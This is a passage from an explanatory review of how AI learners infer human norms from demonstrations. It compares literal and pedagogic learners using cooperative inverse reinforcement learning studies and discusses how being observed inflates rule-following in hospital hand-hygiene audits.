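In the 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues also tested whether showing helps human observers. They showed all 464 demonstrations from the tile experiment to new participants, one each. They told half of them that the player knew about them and was trying to show them which colours were safe.

Observers' accuracy depended much more on what the demonstrator did than on what they believed about her. The odds of judging a colour correctly were about 1.5 times as high for observers who watched someone showing the task as for those who watched someone just doing it. If those watching someone do the task were right 75% of the time, those watching someone show it would be right about 82% of the time. Telling observers that the player was trying to show them something multiplied the odds by only 1.14, which would raise 75% to about 77%, and this effect only just reached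 statistical significance. Yet it raised their confidence as much as watching someone show the task did, by three to four points on a 100-point scale.

The study with jumper tiles supports the same conclusion. Showing the task rather than just doing it more than doubled the odds that the 320 observers answered correctly, but telling observers that the player was trying to show them something made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that this information could add little because the demonstrations were already clear and observers had only two possibilities to choose between.

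Interpretation can matter more when a demonstration is ambiguous. *Communication in Action* reanalyses an experiment by Butler and Markman in which a researcher, while tidying up, put a magnetic block on some paper clips, which stuck to it. She seemed to drop the block by accident in front of some children, placed it deliberately in front of others, and told the rest to watch before she placed it. The children then got similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds who had been told to watch tried much harder to pick up clips with them than the other four-year-olds did. They seem to have taken the demonstration as a lesson about blocks of that kind. Three-year-olds did not show the same pattern.

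Ho and colleagues explain this by saying that knowing a teacher's intention strengthens whatever the evidence already suggested. The child may reason that if the teacher took the trouble to show something, it must be true in general.

### What teaching does to an inferred norm

Nobody in the grid experiments was teaching a norm, so applying their results to norms is partly inference. The work with children comes closest to testing that inference. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, found that children can treat a new action as having a right and a wrong way even if nobody teaches it to them or says "this is the way it goes". But teaching affects how firmly they hold the norm, according to Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength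 of normative inferences*.

The model predicts that teachers will exaggerate, and the loops and detours confirm this for coloured tiles. The nurse from the first section, with a time cost of $c = 1$, illustrates what exaggeration could do to a norm. Suppose she thinks the learner is deciding whether the weight she gives to clean hands is $w = 1$ or $w = 3$. If it is 3, she would clean her hands 88% of the time when nobody was learning from her. If she is showing the learner her weight with $\alpha = 4$, treating each occasion as a separate lesson, she would clean them 99% of the time. A literal learner free to consider any weight would then infer $w = 5.8$.

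Honest teaching can also make a norm look weaker than it is. If the nurse's true weight is 1, and she wants to show that she cares less about clean hands than the learner might think, she cleans them only 4% of the time instead of 50%. The learner then infers a weight of about −2.2, as if she disliked having clean hands. In both cases, she pushes the learner away from the other weight she thinks it might infer.

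The error comes from her mistake about which weights the learner is considering. If she knew that it was comparing a whole range of weights, and could plan ten occasions together, the best way to convey $w = 1$ would be to clean her hands on exactly five of them. Someone simply doing the task would also clean their hands five times on average, so a literal learner would infer the right weight. But the nurse probably has no idea how the AI works. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of uncertainty, since it assumes that the person showing the task knows exactly how each action will change the observer's beliefs.

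Teachers may also choose clear cases. Someone teaching an AI when it is acceptable to interrupt a colleague might demonstrate with a fire alarm and idle gossip, and skip the moderately urgent phone call. If the AI treats these examples as a random sample of office life, it will get the descriptive norm wrong, because the teacher chose them to be instructive, regardless of how often they happen.

Whether the AI also gets the boundary of the rule wrong depends on what the teacher thinks the AI already knows. Under Shafto and colleagues' model, a good example rules out a mistaken alternative. The fire alarm and the gossip do this well for a learner that might not realise there is a rule at all, while the phone call is better for one that knows the rule but not where it stops. The model therefore predicts that teachers will prefer clear cases when they think of the AI as a complete beginner.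 It seems likely that they do think of it this way, but none of these experiments tested that.

A third bias is that teachers may leave out exceptions. A nurse may skip cleaning her hands when a patient's heart stops, and her colleagues would approve. They would not approve if she skipped it because she was tired. A nurse who is teaching the rule has a reason to avoid both, because a literal learner would take either as a sign that the rule matters less. Leaving out the lapses brings the data closer to the injunctive norm, but leaving out the emergencies takes it further away. An AI that learned only from her lessons might expect staff to clean their hands before responding to a cardiac arrest.

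*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing whether exceptions get lost. In each pair of participants, one taught the other which coloured shapes earned points, either by demonstration or by chat messages. Some rules depended on a single feature, such as colour, and others on combinations of features. Both methods worked for simple rules, but demonstration did much worse than language for complicated ones. People who learned from demonstrations tended to infer a rule simpler than the true one. For example, a learner might see the teacher collect mostly triangles and conclude that all triangles earn points.

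The evidence for this simplification is weak, because the effect was only just statistically significant. It is also unclear who caused it. The learners may have preferred simple rules, or, as Sumers and colleagues point out, the teachers may have deliberately taught a simplified rule that was good enough to earn points. The rules were also about shapes, so unlike social norms, they could be broken without offending anyone.

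Their second experiment gives a reason to doubt that people asked to teach always show a task rather than just do it. In 75% of the demonstrations, teachers collected as many points as they could. This may have been the most useful thing to show, or they may not have thought of anything better. The teachers found teaching by demonstration easy even when the rule was fairly complicated, but their learners found the same task hard.

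Language was better for complicated rules because teachers could name the features that mattered. When Sumers and colleagues hid the colours and shapes, leaving teachers able to see only which objects earned points, those who taught by chat did much worse, while those who taught by demonstration were largely unaffected. A nurse does know how a cardiac arrest differs from an ordinary bedside visit, so she could tell the AI about the exception even if she would never demonstrate it.

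## Should the learner assume that it is being taught?

When a nurse exaggerates to teach an AI about clean hands, a literal learner, which assumes she is just doing her job, overestimates how much she cares about them. A pedagogic learner, which assumes she is teaching, could allow for the exaggeration and learn more from each thing she did. But if she was only doing her job, it would read lessons into ordinary behaviour. The AI's designers often won't know whether she was teaching, so they need to estimate how much each assumption would improve the AI's inferences if it were right and distort them if it were wrong.

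### Why people have a reason to teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that ordinary IRL leaves out many useful kinds of teaching because it assumes that people do a task efficiently. For example, someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot gives it a poor lesson. She would do better to show it where she keeps the spare coffee and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

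*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* models the interaction between a person and a robot as a game, called CIRL. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot will earn more for her if it understands what she wants, so she has a reason to teach it even if nobody asks her to.

In the paper's main example, a person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each while a robot watches. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1.

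Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she very slightly prefers staples. Alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a literal learner that sees two staples concludes only that she prefers staples by some unknown amount. It then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

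The same calculation shows that she should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert working alone would do so only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to prove that there are games in which acting like a lone expert is not the person's best move. It can still be her best move for some values of $\theta$, such as 0.9, where she should make two paperclips, as a lone expert would.

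In another simulation, a person steered a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that was but little else. A teacher visited both good areas, which gave the robot a much better idea of the whole grid. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of values, the robot earned more after watching the teacher than after watching the expert.

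However, the robot was a literal learner both in these simulations and in the office example, where a pedagogic learner would have made the same batches. All of the gain came from the person's decision to teach. These results are a good reason to expect people to teach, but they don't show that a learner benefits from assuming it is being taught.

### Teaching by leaving something out

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) give an example in which the outcome depends on whether the robot assumes it is being taught. A simulated cook wants to make soup, which contains no spinach, but her robot initially believes she wants salad, which does. She can't or won't tell it otherwise. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach.

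A literal learner assumes the cook is acting as if it already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out what she wants. A pedagogic learner sees the same actions but reasons that a cook who wanted salad would have added the spinach. It concludes that she must want soup and helps her finish the meal.

In a version with four recipes, Fisac and colleagues compared two kinds of cook-robot pair. In the first, the cook took account of what the robot would infer from her actions, and the robot expected her to. In the second, she ignored what it would infer, and it interpreted her actions literally. When the cook was fairly reliable, the first pair made the right dish 97% of the time and the second 46%. When she was very erratic, the rates fell to 29% and 24%. Because both the cook and the robot differed between pairs, these figures don't separate the benefit of teaching from the benefit of expecting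 to be taught.

Later work found similar benefits in other simulations. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger problems of this kind. The simulated person again taught, and the robot earned more reward by interpreting her behaviour as teaching. Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022), in *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*, paired artificial tutors that taught with artificial learners that expected it, and these pairs did substantially better than standard learning from demonstration. However, researchers who program both sides can make sure that the learner is right about its teacher, which they can't guarantee when an AI learns from real people.

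Even a learner that is right to expect teaching may misunderstand the lesson. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a red or a blue button to tell a robot which of two objects to pick up. Using the red button for the red object seems natural, but the opposite code would work just as well if both the person and the robot expected it. People usually settle on the obvious code, but the obvious code is less clear when a nurse pauses at the door of an isolation room, which could mean "don't go in" or "put on a gown here".

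### Which mistake is worse?

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare two mistakes a learner can make about a person. The learner can treat a teacher as someone who is only doing the task, or treat someone who is only doing the task as a teacher. They prove that if the person and the learner share a payoff, the second mistake is never better than the first, whatever the task.

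Let $U$ be the payoff that the person and the learner share. Its first subscript is the person, who is either teaching (T) or doing the task (D), and its second is the learner, which is either pedagogic (P) or literal (L). Then

$$U_{TP} \ge U_{TL} \ge U_{DL} \ge U_{DP}$$

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

- A pedagogic learner is by definition the best possible partner for a teacher, so swapping it for a literal learner can't raise the payoff.
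- A teacher chooses her actions to help a literal learner, so swapping her for someone who is only doing the task can't raise the payoff either.
- A literal learner is by definition the best possible partner for someone who is doing the task, so swapping it for a pedagogic learner again can't raise the payoff.

In the orange tile example from the last section, people who are only doing the task go straight 70% of the time even when the tile is safe, while people who are teaching rarely do. After seeing someone go straight, a literal learner is therefore 58% sure that the tile is dangerous, and a pedagogic learner is 95% sure.

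Both learners think the tile is probably dangerous, so the difference between them matters only if a decision depends on how sure they are. Suppose the learner can later take a shortcut over an orange tile, gaining 2 points if it is safe and losing 1 if it is not. The shortcut is worth taking at a 58% chance of danger but not at 95%. If the tile is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, the learner's average gain is as follows.

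| | Person is doing the task | Person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pedagogic learner | 0.28 | 0.94 |

The numbers match Milli and Dragan's ranking. The worst combination is a pedagogic learner with someone who is only doing the task, because the learner misses the short cut 70% of the time when the tile is safe.

But the ranking doesn't settle which learner to build. That depends on how common teaching is and on how much the learner stands to gain or lose, and the theorem doesn't cover either. Here the pedagogic learner gains 0.44 points over the literal one if the person is teaching and loses 0.22 if she isn't, so it is the better choice if more than about a third of people are teaching. If the penalty for a dangerous tile were only 0.2 points, the learner would gain less from avoiding it, and 93% of people would have to be teaching for the pedagogic learner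 to be better.

The proof also assumes that trying to teach a literal learner never makes things worse. The nurse in the last section broke this assumption, because her exaggeration led a literal learner to overestimate a weight that it would have inferred correctly if she had worked normally. The theorem therefore doesn't cover her. It also doesn't cover a nurse who wants a more lenient rule than the hospital does, because that nurse and the learner don't share a payoff.

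### A test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested their result on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected in the coloured-tile game. Each learner had to guess which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours a player had been told about. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did worse with players who were doing the task than the literal learner did with players who were showing it.

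Milli and Dragan also found, unexpectedly, that the pedagogic learner did slightly worse than the literal one even with players who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. When they replaced the real players with simulated ones who followed the model of teaching exactly, the pedagogic learner did better, as expected. So it did worse with real teachers because they differed from the model, even though researchers had tuned the model to resemble these same teachers' demonstrations.

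People who are asked to teach don't always do so. The model of doing better described 90% of the players who were doing the task, but the model of teaching better described only 70% of those who were showing it. Sumers and colleagues similarly found that teachers often just collected as many points as they could. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% were teaching, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

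Milli and Dragan acknowledge that this can't be the whole explanation, because a pedagogic learner with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must also depart from the model in unidentified ways, which Milli and Dragan regard as the strongest reason to prefer a literal learner.

The test favoured the literal learner in one respect. The learner only had to decide whether each colour was safe or carried a two-point penalty, so it could not overestimate how bad a dangerous tile was. The last section showed that a literal learner can make this mistake when a teacher exaggerates. A learner that has to work out how much people care about a norm would risk making it.

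Human observers coped better with the same demonstrations. When Ho and colleagues told people that a player was trying to show them something, their accuracy improved slightly, and the researchers found no sign that the effect depended on whether the player really was. Perhaps people don't rely fully on what they have been told, and read the player's moves literally when they don't look like a lesson.

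### When a missing action looks like a rule

In the tile game, a player who goes straight doesn't step on the orange tile, and a pedagogic learner, which expects to be taught, treats this omission as a warning. On a hospital ward, such a learner would have far more omissions to interpret, and it could read them as prohibitions or permissions that nobody intended. If a nurse never sits on a patient's bed because she is too busy, the learner may conclude that sitting there is forbidden, since a teacher would have shown that it was allowed. If she doesn't clean her hands before drawing a curtain, the learner may conclude that cleaning them is unnecessary, since a teacher would have shown that it mattered.

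More observation doesn't necessarily correct this. Suppose the orange tile is safe, and someone who is only doing the task steps on it in three rounds out of ten, as she would on average. After the ten rounds, a literal learner assigns a 96% probability to the tile being safe, while a pedagogic learner that treats each round as a separate lesson assigns a 97% probability to it being dangerous.

A teacher would be unlikely to behave like this whether the tile was safe or dangerous. But avoiding a safe tile seven times is even less likely than stepping on a dangerous one three times, so the pedagogic learner wrongly infers that the tile is dangerous. More rounds in the same proportion would make it more certain of this.

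Some omissions are deliberate, like the cook's decision not to add spinach. Butler and Tomasello (2016) describe research in which children took account of what a demonstrator deliberately left out when judging whether he was being helpful. These children could recognise an omission because they already knew what he had to communicate. An AI that is still learning a ward's norms lacks that knowledge, so it can't easily tell which of the many things a nurse didn't do were part of a lesson.

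### Leaving the question open

A learner can avoid choosing in advance by treating teaching as one more thing to infer. If $t$ is the probability that the person is teaching, the learner can use

$$P(j \mid R) = t\,P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) + (1-t)\,P_{\text{do}}(j \mid R)$$

where $j$ is the route she takes and $R$ her reward function, as before. With $t = 0.5$, a straight route makes the orange tile 72% likely to be dangerous, which is between the literal learner's 58% and the pedagogic learner's 95%.

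The person's actions also change $t$. If she makes a detour, the probability that she is teaching rises from 50% to 73%, because people who are only doing the task seldom make one. After the ten rounds described above, this learner would calculate a probability of almost zero that the player was teaching. It would then give the tile a 96% chance of being safe, as the literal learner does.

This works well in the example because the learner has accurate models of both doing and teaching. Milli and Dragan tried a similar idea on the real demonstrations, using a model that allowed a player to follow either policy at each move. The best-fitting version gave the two policies equal weight. It predicted the moves of people who were teaching far better than either policy alone, but a learner that used it was no better at inferring which colours were safe.

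Their explanation is that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at revealing what they value. They illustrate this with nine observations of people who have one of two sets of values. A model that matches how often each action occurs gives the true values a combined probability of 12.5%, while a model that predicts the actions less well gives them 14.8%. (The paper prints an expression equal to 9.9% for the second model, which would reverse the conclusion, but its own tables imply 14.8%.)

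That example depends on an incorrect prior, which treats the two sets of values as equally common when one is twice as common in the data. The less accurate model happens to compensate for this error. In the tile game all eight combinations were equally common, so there must be another reason why the mixture didn't help. Even a mixture with 99% of one policy and 1% of the other predicted people's moves far better than a pure policy did. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from no longer treating some moves people actually made as almost impossible, which need not make it any clearer which colours are safe.

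### Signs that someone is teaching

Milli and Dragan's learners had only the players' moves as evidence. A learner in a hospital might also see where a nurse is looking and know what the hospital has told her.

Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, found that people see movements as communicative when the movements are unlikely to serve a purpose in the world, especially when they are repetitive. The players who looped back and forth over safe tiles gave this kind of sign that their actions were meant for an observer.

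But an action that seems pointless doesn't necessarily look like communication. In *Communicating through Acting*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 students one-second videos of an actress making everyday movements, such as drinking from a mug, with the object in her hand, on the table within reach, or missing. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the movements as most communicative when the object was on the table (5.3), followed by when she was holding it (4.2) and when it was missing (3.9).

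Students correctly identified the action 85% of the time when the object was on the table, but only 42% of the time when it was missing. An action seems to look most communicative when people can tell what it is normally for and can see that it isn't achieving that purpose.

This makes it hard to recognise when someone is teaching a norm. A nurse who cleans her hands to teach an AI really does clean them, just as the actress really does hold the mug. Because the action achieves its usual purpose, an observer has little reason to suspect that she is teaching. Looping over tiles is easier to recognise as teaching because it doesn't help the player reach the goal.

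The nurse might also look at the camera or point to the gel before cleaning her hands. In six experiments on word learning, *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (2025) found that gaze and pointing could be enough for people to draw the stronger conclusions that suit deliberate communication, but not when the gestures weren't intended to communicate. An AI would therefore have to distinguish a nurse who looks at its camera to get its attention from one who is checking the clock beside it.

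An announcement is easier to detect, because the hospital can record whether it told the staff about the AI. But Treiman and colleagues found that most people offered information about AI training chose not to read it, and people who know about the training may not be trying to teach. Even in the tile game, where players earned a bonus if their observer did well, the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of them. If the learner used this as a rough guide and set $t$ to 0.7, it would infer from a straight route that the orange tile was 80% likely to be dangerous, instead of the 95% it would infer if it were certain that she was teaching.

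The learner could also ask questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot learning to make coffee might ask what a button does. Similarly, an AI on a ward could ask a nurse whether she deliberately avoids sitting on beds, and it could learn more from her answer than from weeks of watching her.

Another approach, suggested by Milli and Dragan, is to make learners easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate models of teachers. A literal learner has an advantage here because its designers can explain in a sentence how it interprets people. If the nurse knew that the learner was estimating how much clean hands matter to her from how often she cleans them, she would not need to exaggerate and could teach it accurately by working as she normally does.

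## How much does being watched inflate rule-following, and can a learner correct for it?

A nurse may find it hard to work normally while an AI is recording her, even if she doesn't want to teach it or influence the hospital's rules. Hospitals already know this problem, because the standard way to measure hand hygiene is to have auditors watch staff on the wards. The change in behaviour that the auditors cause is an *observer effect*, which medical researchers usually call the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone factory near Chicago where researchers studied workers between 1924 and 1933.

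### Clean hands with and without an auditor

In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) used a system that tracked auditors' movements and logged every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers in two units of a Canadian hospital for eight months. On average, staff used each hallway dispenser within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 for dispensers out of sight at the same time. A week earlier, the rate for the dispensers in sight had been 1.07. In the few minutes before auditors arrived, the rate was 1.50, so the increase wasn't simply due to auditors arriving at busy times. Inside patients' rooms, which auditors seldom entered, dispenser use didn't change significantly.

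The hospital's press release, Medical Xpress's *Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible* (2014), reports that the 60 staff had volunteered for a study of the electronic system, so they knew it was collecting data on them. They still cleaned their hands far more often when a person in a white coat came into view. The sensors may have had some effect, but they clearly didn't make staff behave as if an auditor were always there. The comparison is based on only 12 audits.

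Dispenser counts don't show how often staff should have cleaned their hands, so someone has to watch without the staff knowing. For *Do Physicians Clean Their Hands?* (2016), Kovacs-Litman, Wong and colleagues trained two students to do this while appearing to be on ordinary placements in a Toronto hospital. The students saw staff clean their hands on 50.0% of the 1,597 occasions when they should have. Over the same period, the hospital's auditors, who watched openly, recorded hand cleaning on 83.7% of 3,309 such occasions.

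The hidden rate matches that of the invented nurse from the first section, with $w = 1$ and $c = 1$. Suppose she cleans her hands 80% of the time when she knows she is being watched. A learner that ignores the effect of being watched, $m$, infers $w = 1 + \ln(0.8/0.2) = 2.39$, which is too high by $m = 1.39$. If the nearest dispenser then breaks and the cost doubles to $c = 2$, the learner predicts 60% compliance, but the nurse will clean her hands only 27% of the time when nobody is watching.

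The learner's designers could easily miss this error. If the nurse is still being watched when the dispenser breaks, she will clean her hands 60% of the time. A test on the watched ward would therefore confirm the prediction and make the designers more confident in a weight that is more than twice as large as it should be.

### Different people react by different amounts

The hidden students in Toronto found that physicians cleaned their hands more reliably than nurses, with 54.2% compliance against 45.1%. Open observation had shown the reverse, with 73.2% for physicians and 85.8% for nurses, which fit the auditors' long-held belief that physicians were worse. Kovacs-Litman and colleagues suggest that nurses, who stay on one ward, recognise auditors more easily than physicians, who rotate.

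Subtracting the hospital's average observer effect wouldn't have corrected this. In the choice model, the overall rise from 50.0% to 83.7% corresponds to $m = 1.64$. Subtracting that amount from both groups' figures under open observation gives 54% for nurses and 35% for physicians. The physicians still look worse because taking the same amount off both groups can't reverse their order.

The pattern also appeared in Taiwan. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) matched 3,047 openly observed occasions for hand hygiene with covertly observed ones by occupation, department, place and time. Overall compliance was 78% when observation was open and 55% when it was hidden. The gap was 30 percentage points for nurses and 11 for physicians. It was 11 points in intensive care and 41 in outpatient clinics, where compliance dropped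 from 65% to 24% when observation was hidden.

A hospital that borrowed Toronto's separate corrections for nurses and physicians would do slightly better. Applied to the Taiwanese figures, these corrections give 42% for nurses and 48% for physicians, whereas hidden observers saw 54% and 57%. They put the two groups in the right order and leave the nurses' figure 12 points out instead of 30, but for physicians they replace an overestimate of about 10 points with an underestimate of about the same size.

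Neither study shows that the audience caused the whole gap. In Taiwan, 82% of the open observers were nurses, while most of the hidden ones were medical students, and the two groups may have noticed different things despite having nearly the same training. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* largely avoided this problem by using the same sensors throughout, in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. The sensors recorded 70.6% compliance when human observers were present and 40.3% when they were not. The observers' own figure was 64.7%, close to what the sensors recorded in their presence. Some of the drop may be due to lower compliance at night, since the sensors ran around the clock.

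Being watched may also change which situations people get into. According to *Impact of observing hand hygiene in practice and research*, health workers may put off or avoid tasks that require clean hands while auditors are around. Imagine a nurse who normally has ten such tasks in an hour and cleans her hands for five. When the auditor arrives, she postpones four of the tasks for which she wouldn't have cleaned her hands. Her compliance rises to five out of six, or 83%, although she cleans her hands no more often than usual. Avoidance can't explain the whole observer effect, because staff in the dispenser study did clean their hands more often. But a learner that assumes being watched changes only how people act, and not which situations they get into, could misjudge both the norm and the size of the observer effect.

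### Doctors who slipped back

If people get used to an observer, a learner could wait until they do. The best evidence that people adjust this way comes from doctors in the Arusha region of Tanzania. In *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect* (Leonard and Masatu, 2006), the quality of care that patients reported was steady before a research team arrived, rose by 13 percentage points when the team arrived, and then fell steadily. Between the 10th and 15th consultations, it began to look much as it had before.

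Leonard and Masatu (2008), in *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap*, measured this by asking patients who had just left the doctor which questions and examinations from a standard checklist they had received. This let them measure consultations that nobody on the team had seen. They interviewed 320 patients at 11 facilities, some of whom had seen the observed doctors' colleagues, whom the team never watched. Those colleagues' care didn't change significantly when the team arrived, so the rise in the observed doctors' care wasn't a general reaction to the team's arrival, and the later fall is unlikely to be due to the time of day.

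These doctors had good reason to relax, because the researchers told them that the study would not affect them, sat in silence and gave no feedback. A nurse whose recorded behaviour will shape the hospital's rules can't dismiss the learner as harmless, so she may never get as used to it as the doctors did. In the ultimatum-game experiments, some people who had trained an AI kept up their new behaviour days after the training had ended.

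In their 2008 paper, Leonard and Masatu also examine why some doctors reacted more than others. They assume that a doctor provides some fraction of the best care he can, that this fraction rises with scrutiny, and that each extra bit of scrutiny adds less than the last. A doctor already under close supervision should then react little to one more observer. In their data, most of the improvement came from doctors in public facilities, where supervisors had little power to act on what they found. One doctor described a supervisor who stayed in his car and had the logbooks brought out to sign.

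A small reaction to being watched is ambiguous. A nurse who doesn't change her behaviour when an AI arrives may not care much about being watched, or she may already have been adjusting her behaviour for a strict ward manager. In the second case, the AI would be wrong to infer that she would act the same way if no one were watching.

One finding suggests the observer effect can be useful as well as misleading. In three organisations, doctors ordered more laboratory tests when the researchers had just arrived, but in a fourth they ordered fewer. Doctors on the research team had already suspected that this organisation ordered tests its patients didn't need. The head of one of its facilities later said it had asked its doctors to order more tests to look for undetected conditions. Leonard and Masatu infer that the doctors were uncomfortable with the policy once they considered how a colleague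 would see it.

A learner should discard the observed consultations when estimating how many tests these doctors usually order. To infer their injunctive norm, it should look at how their behaviour changed when a colleague came in, because they moved towards what they thought a colleague would approve of. The 50% measured covertly in Toronto is likewise the better estimate of what staff do, and the jump to 84% is good evidence that they know what they are supposed to do.

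### Where watching changes little

Police body cameras ought to produce a large observer effect, since they follow an officer from one encounter to the next. Marginal Revolution's *The Effect of Police Body Cameras* (2015) quotes the first randomised trial, which assigned nearly 1,000 shifts to be worked with or without cameras. The trial reported sharp falls in the use of force and in complaints from the public.

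Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) then ran a much larger trial in Washington, DC, randomly assigning 2,224 officers to receive cameras or not and tracking them for at least seven months. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, they report very small and statistically insignificant effects on force, complaints and other outcomes. They have since published five corrections, and *Errata on Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019)* states that none changes a conclusion.

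This may be because officers got used to the cameras within a few weeks, or expected that nobody would watch most of the footage. They may already have been acting for colleagues and bystanders, like the well-supervised doctors in Tanzania. The use of force may also depend more on the situation than on how an officer wants to look. We can't tell from the trial which of these is right, but it means a hospital shouldn't assume a camera will have the same effect as an auditor.

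Reviews of many experiments also find smaller effects than the hospital studies. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) combined experiments on pictures of watching eyes and found that the pictures did not make people more generous. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) looked at observation more broadly and found that people behave a little better when others can see them, with an average correlation of about 0.14.

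*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure the effect of taking part in research. In eight studies where people were observed or knew that researchers were studying them, the odds of the behaviour were 1.21 times as high. In the five randomised trials that could be combined, the odds were 1.06 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but many of these trials tested the effect of answering questions rather than being watched. Three controlled studies of health professionals showed no effect. McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there is no single Hawthorne effect, and that the size of any effect depends heavily on the task and the setting.

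In the choice model with $\alpha = 1$, $m$ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which an audience multiplies the odds, so we can compare these results on one scale. The values of $m$ below are calculated from the published percentages and odds.

| Who was observed | Usual rate | Rate when openly observed | Implied $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto nurses (Kovacs-Litman and colleagues) | 45% | 86% | 2.0 |
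| Taiwanese nurses (Wu and colleagues) | 54% | 84% | 1.5 |
| São Paulo intensive care staff | 40% | 71% | 1.3 |
| Toronto physicians (Kovacs-Litman and colleagues) | 54% | 73% | 0.8 |
| Taiwanese physicians (Wu and colleagues) | 57% | 68% | 0.5 |
| Tanzanian doctors, on arrival (Leonard and Masatu) | 50% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Eight studies combined (McCambridge and colleagues) | – | – | 0.2 |

The invented nurse's $m$ of 1.39 is therefore realistic for hand hygiene but far too large for observation in general. Hand hygiene may be an extreme case, because it takes a few seconds and everyone on a ward knows the rule. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists ease of compliance, low usual compliance and frequent opportunities as factors that influence the effect. For a norm that is harder to follow, or that people disagree about, $m$ might be much smaller,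 but an AI designer who simply assumed so could be badly wrong.

### Why an audience matters

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2006) model a person who cares about what others will conclude from her actions. A simplified version for the nurse is

$$m = x\,\mu\,\big[E(w \mid \text{clean}) - E(w \mid \text{skip})\big]$$

Here $x$ is how visible her choice is and $\mu$ is her *image concern*, or how much she cares how her choice makes her look. The bracket is the difference between the weight $w$ an observer would expect her to have after seeing her clean her hands and the weight they would expect after seeing her skip it. If the observer would expect the same $w$ either way, cleaning her hands does nothing for her image.

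Suppose that half the nurses on a ward have $w = 0$ and half have $w = 2$, that $c = 1$, and that $x\mu = 1.5$. When unwatched, the first group clean their hands 27% of the time and the second group 73%. An observer who expected these rates would put a nurse's expected weight at 1.46 after seeing her clean her hands and 0.54 after seeing her skip it. The difference is 0.92, so $m$ would be 1.39.

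But a sensible observer knows that the nurses are partly performing, and they know that he knows. When everyone's expectations are consistent, $m$ settles at 1.31, and the nurses clean their hands 58% and 91% of the time. A nurse now gets less credit for cleaning, because the observer's estimate after seeing it is only 1.22, and more blame for skipping, because his estimate then drops to 0.35. These changes nearly cancel out, so the pressure to perform hardly falls.

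Bénabou and Tirole use the same reasoning to explain how paying people for a good deed can discourage it. An observer can't tell whether someone who was paid acted out of kindness or greed, so that person gets less credit. A hospital that paid nurses to demonstrate good hygiene for an AI might strengthen their financial motive while weakening their motive to earn credit.

The direction of the effect depends on what people think their audience values. In research by Jonas Görgen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse, people who thought an AI rather than a human recruiter would assess them tried to appear more analytical and less intuitive (Rotterdam School of Management, 2025). The University of St. Gallen, where two of the researchers work, reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants, covering real job applications as well as online experiments. According to HR Dive, the researchers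 attribute the change to a common belief that AI assessments prioritise analytical traits.

People act on that belief whether or not it is true. A learner observing a ward might therefore see more evidence for norms that people expect an AI to value, such as following a checklist, and less for norms such as staying to comfort a frightened patient. Its evidence would then reflect the nurses' assumptions about AI. Nobody in these studies was teaching a norm, so applying the finding to norm learning is a guess.

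Image concern can also lead people away from the goal of a task. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) had 220 Americans identify blurred images. After each answer, they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. A \$5 bonus depended only on whether their answer in one random round was correct, and everyone had a short video call at the end to find out whether they had won it. Almog told half of them that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

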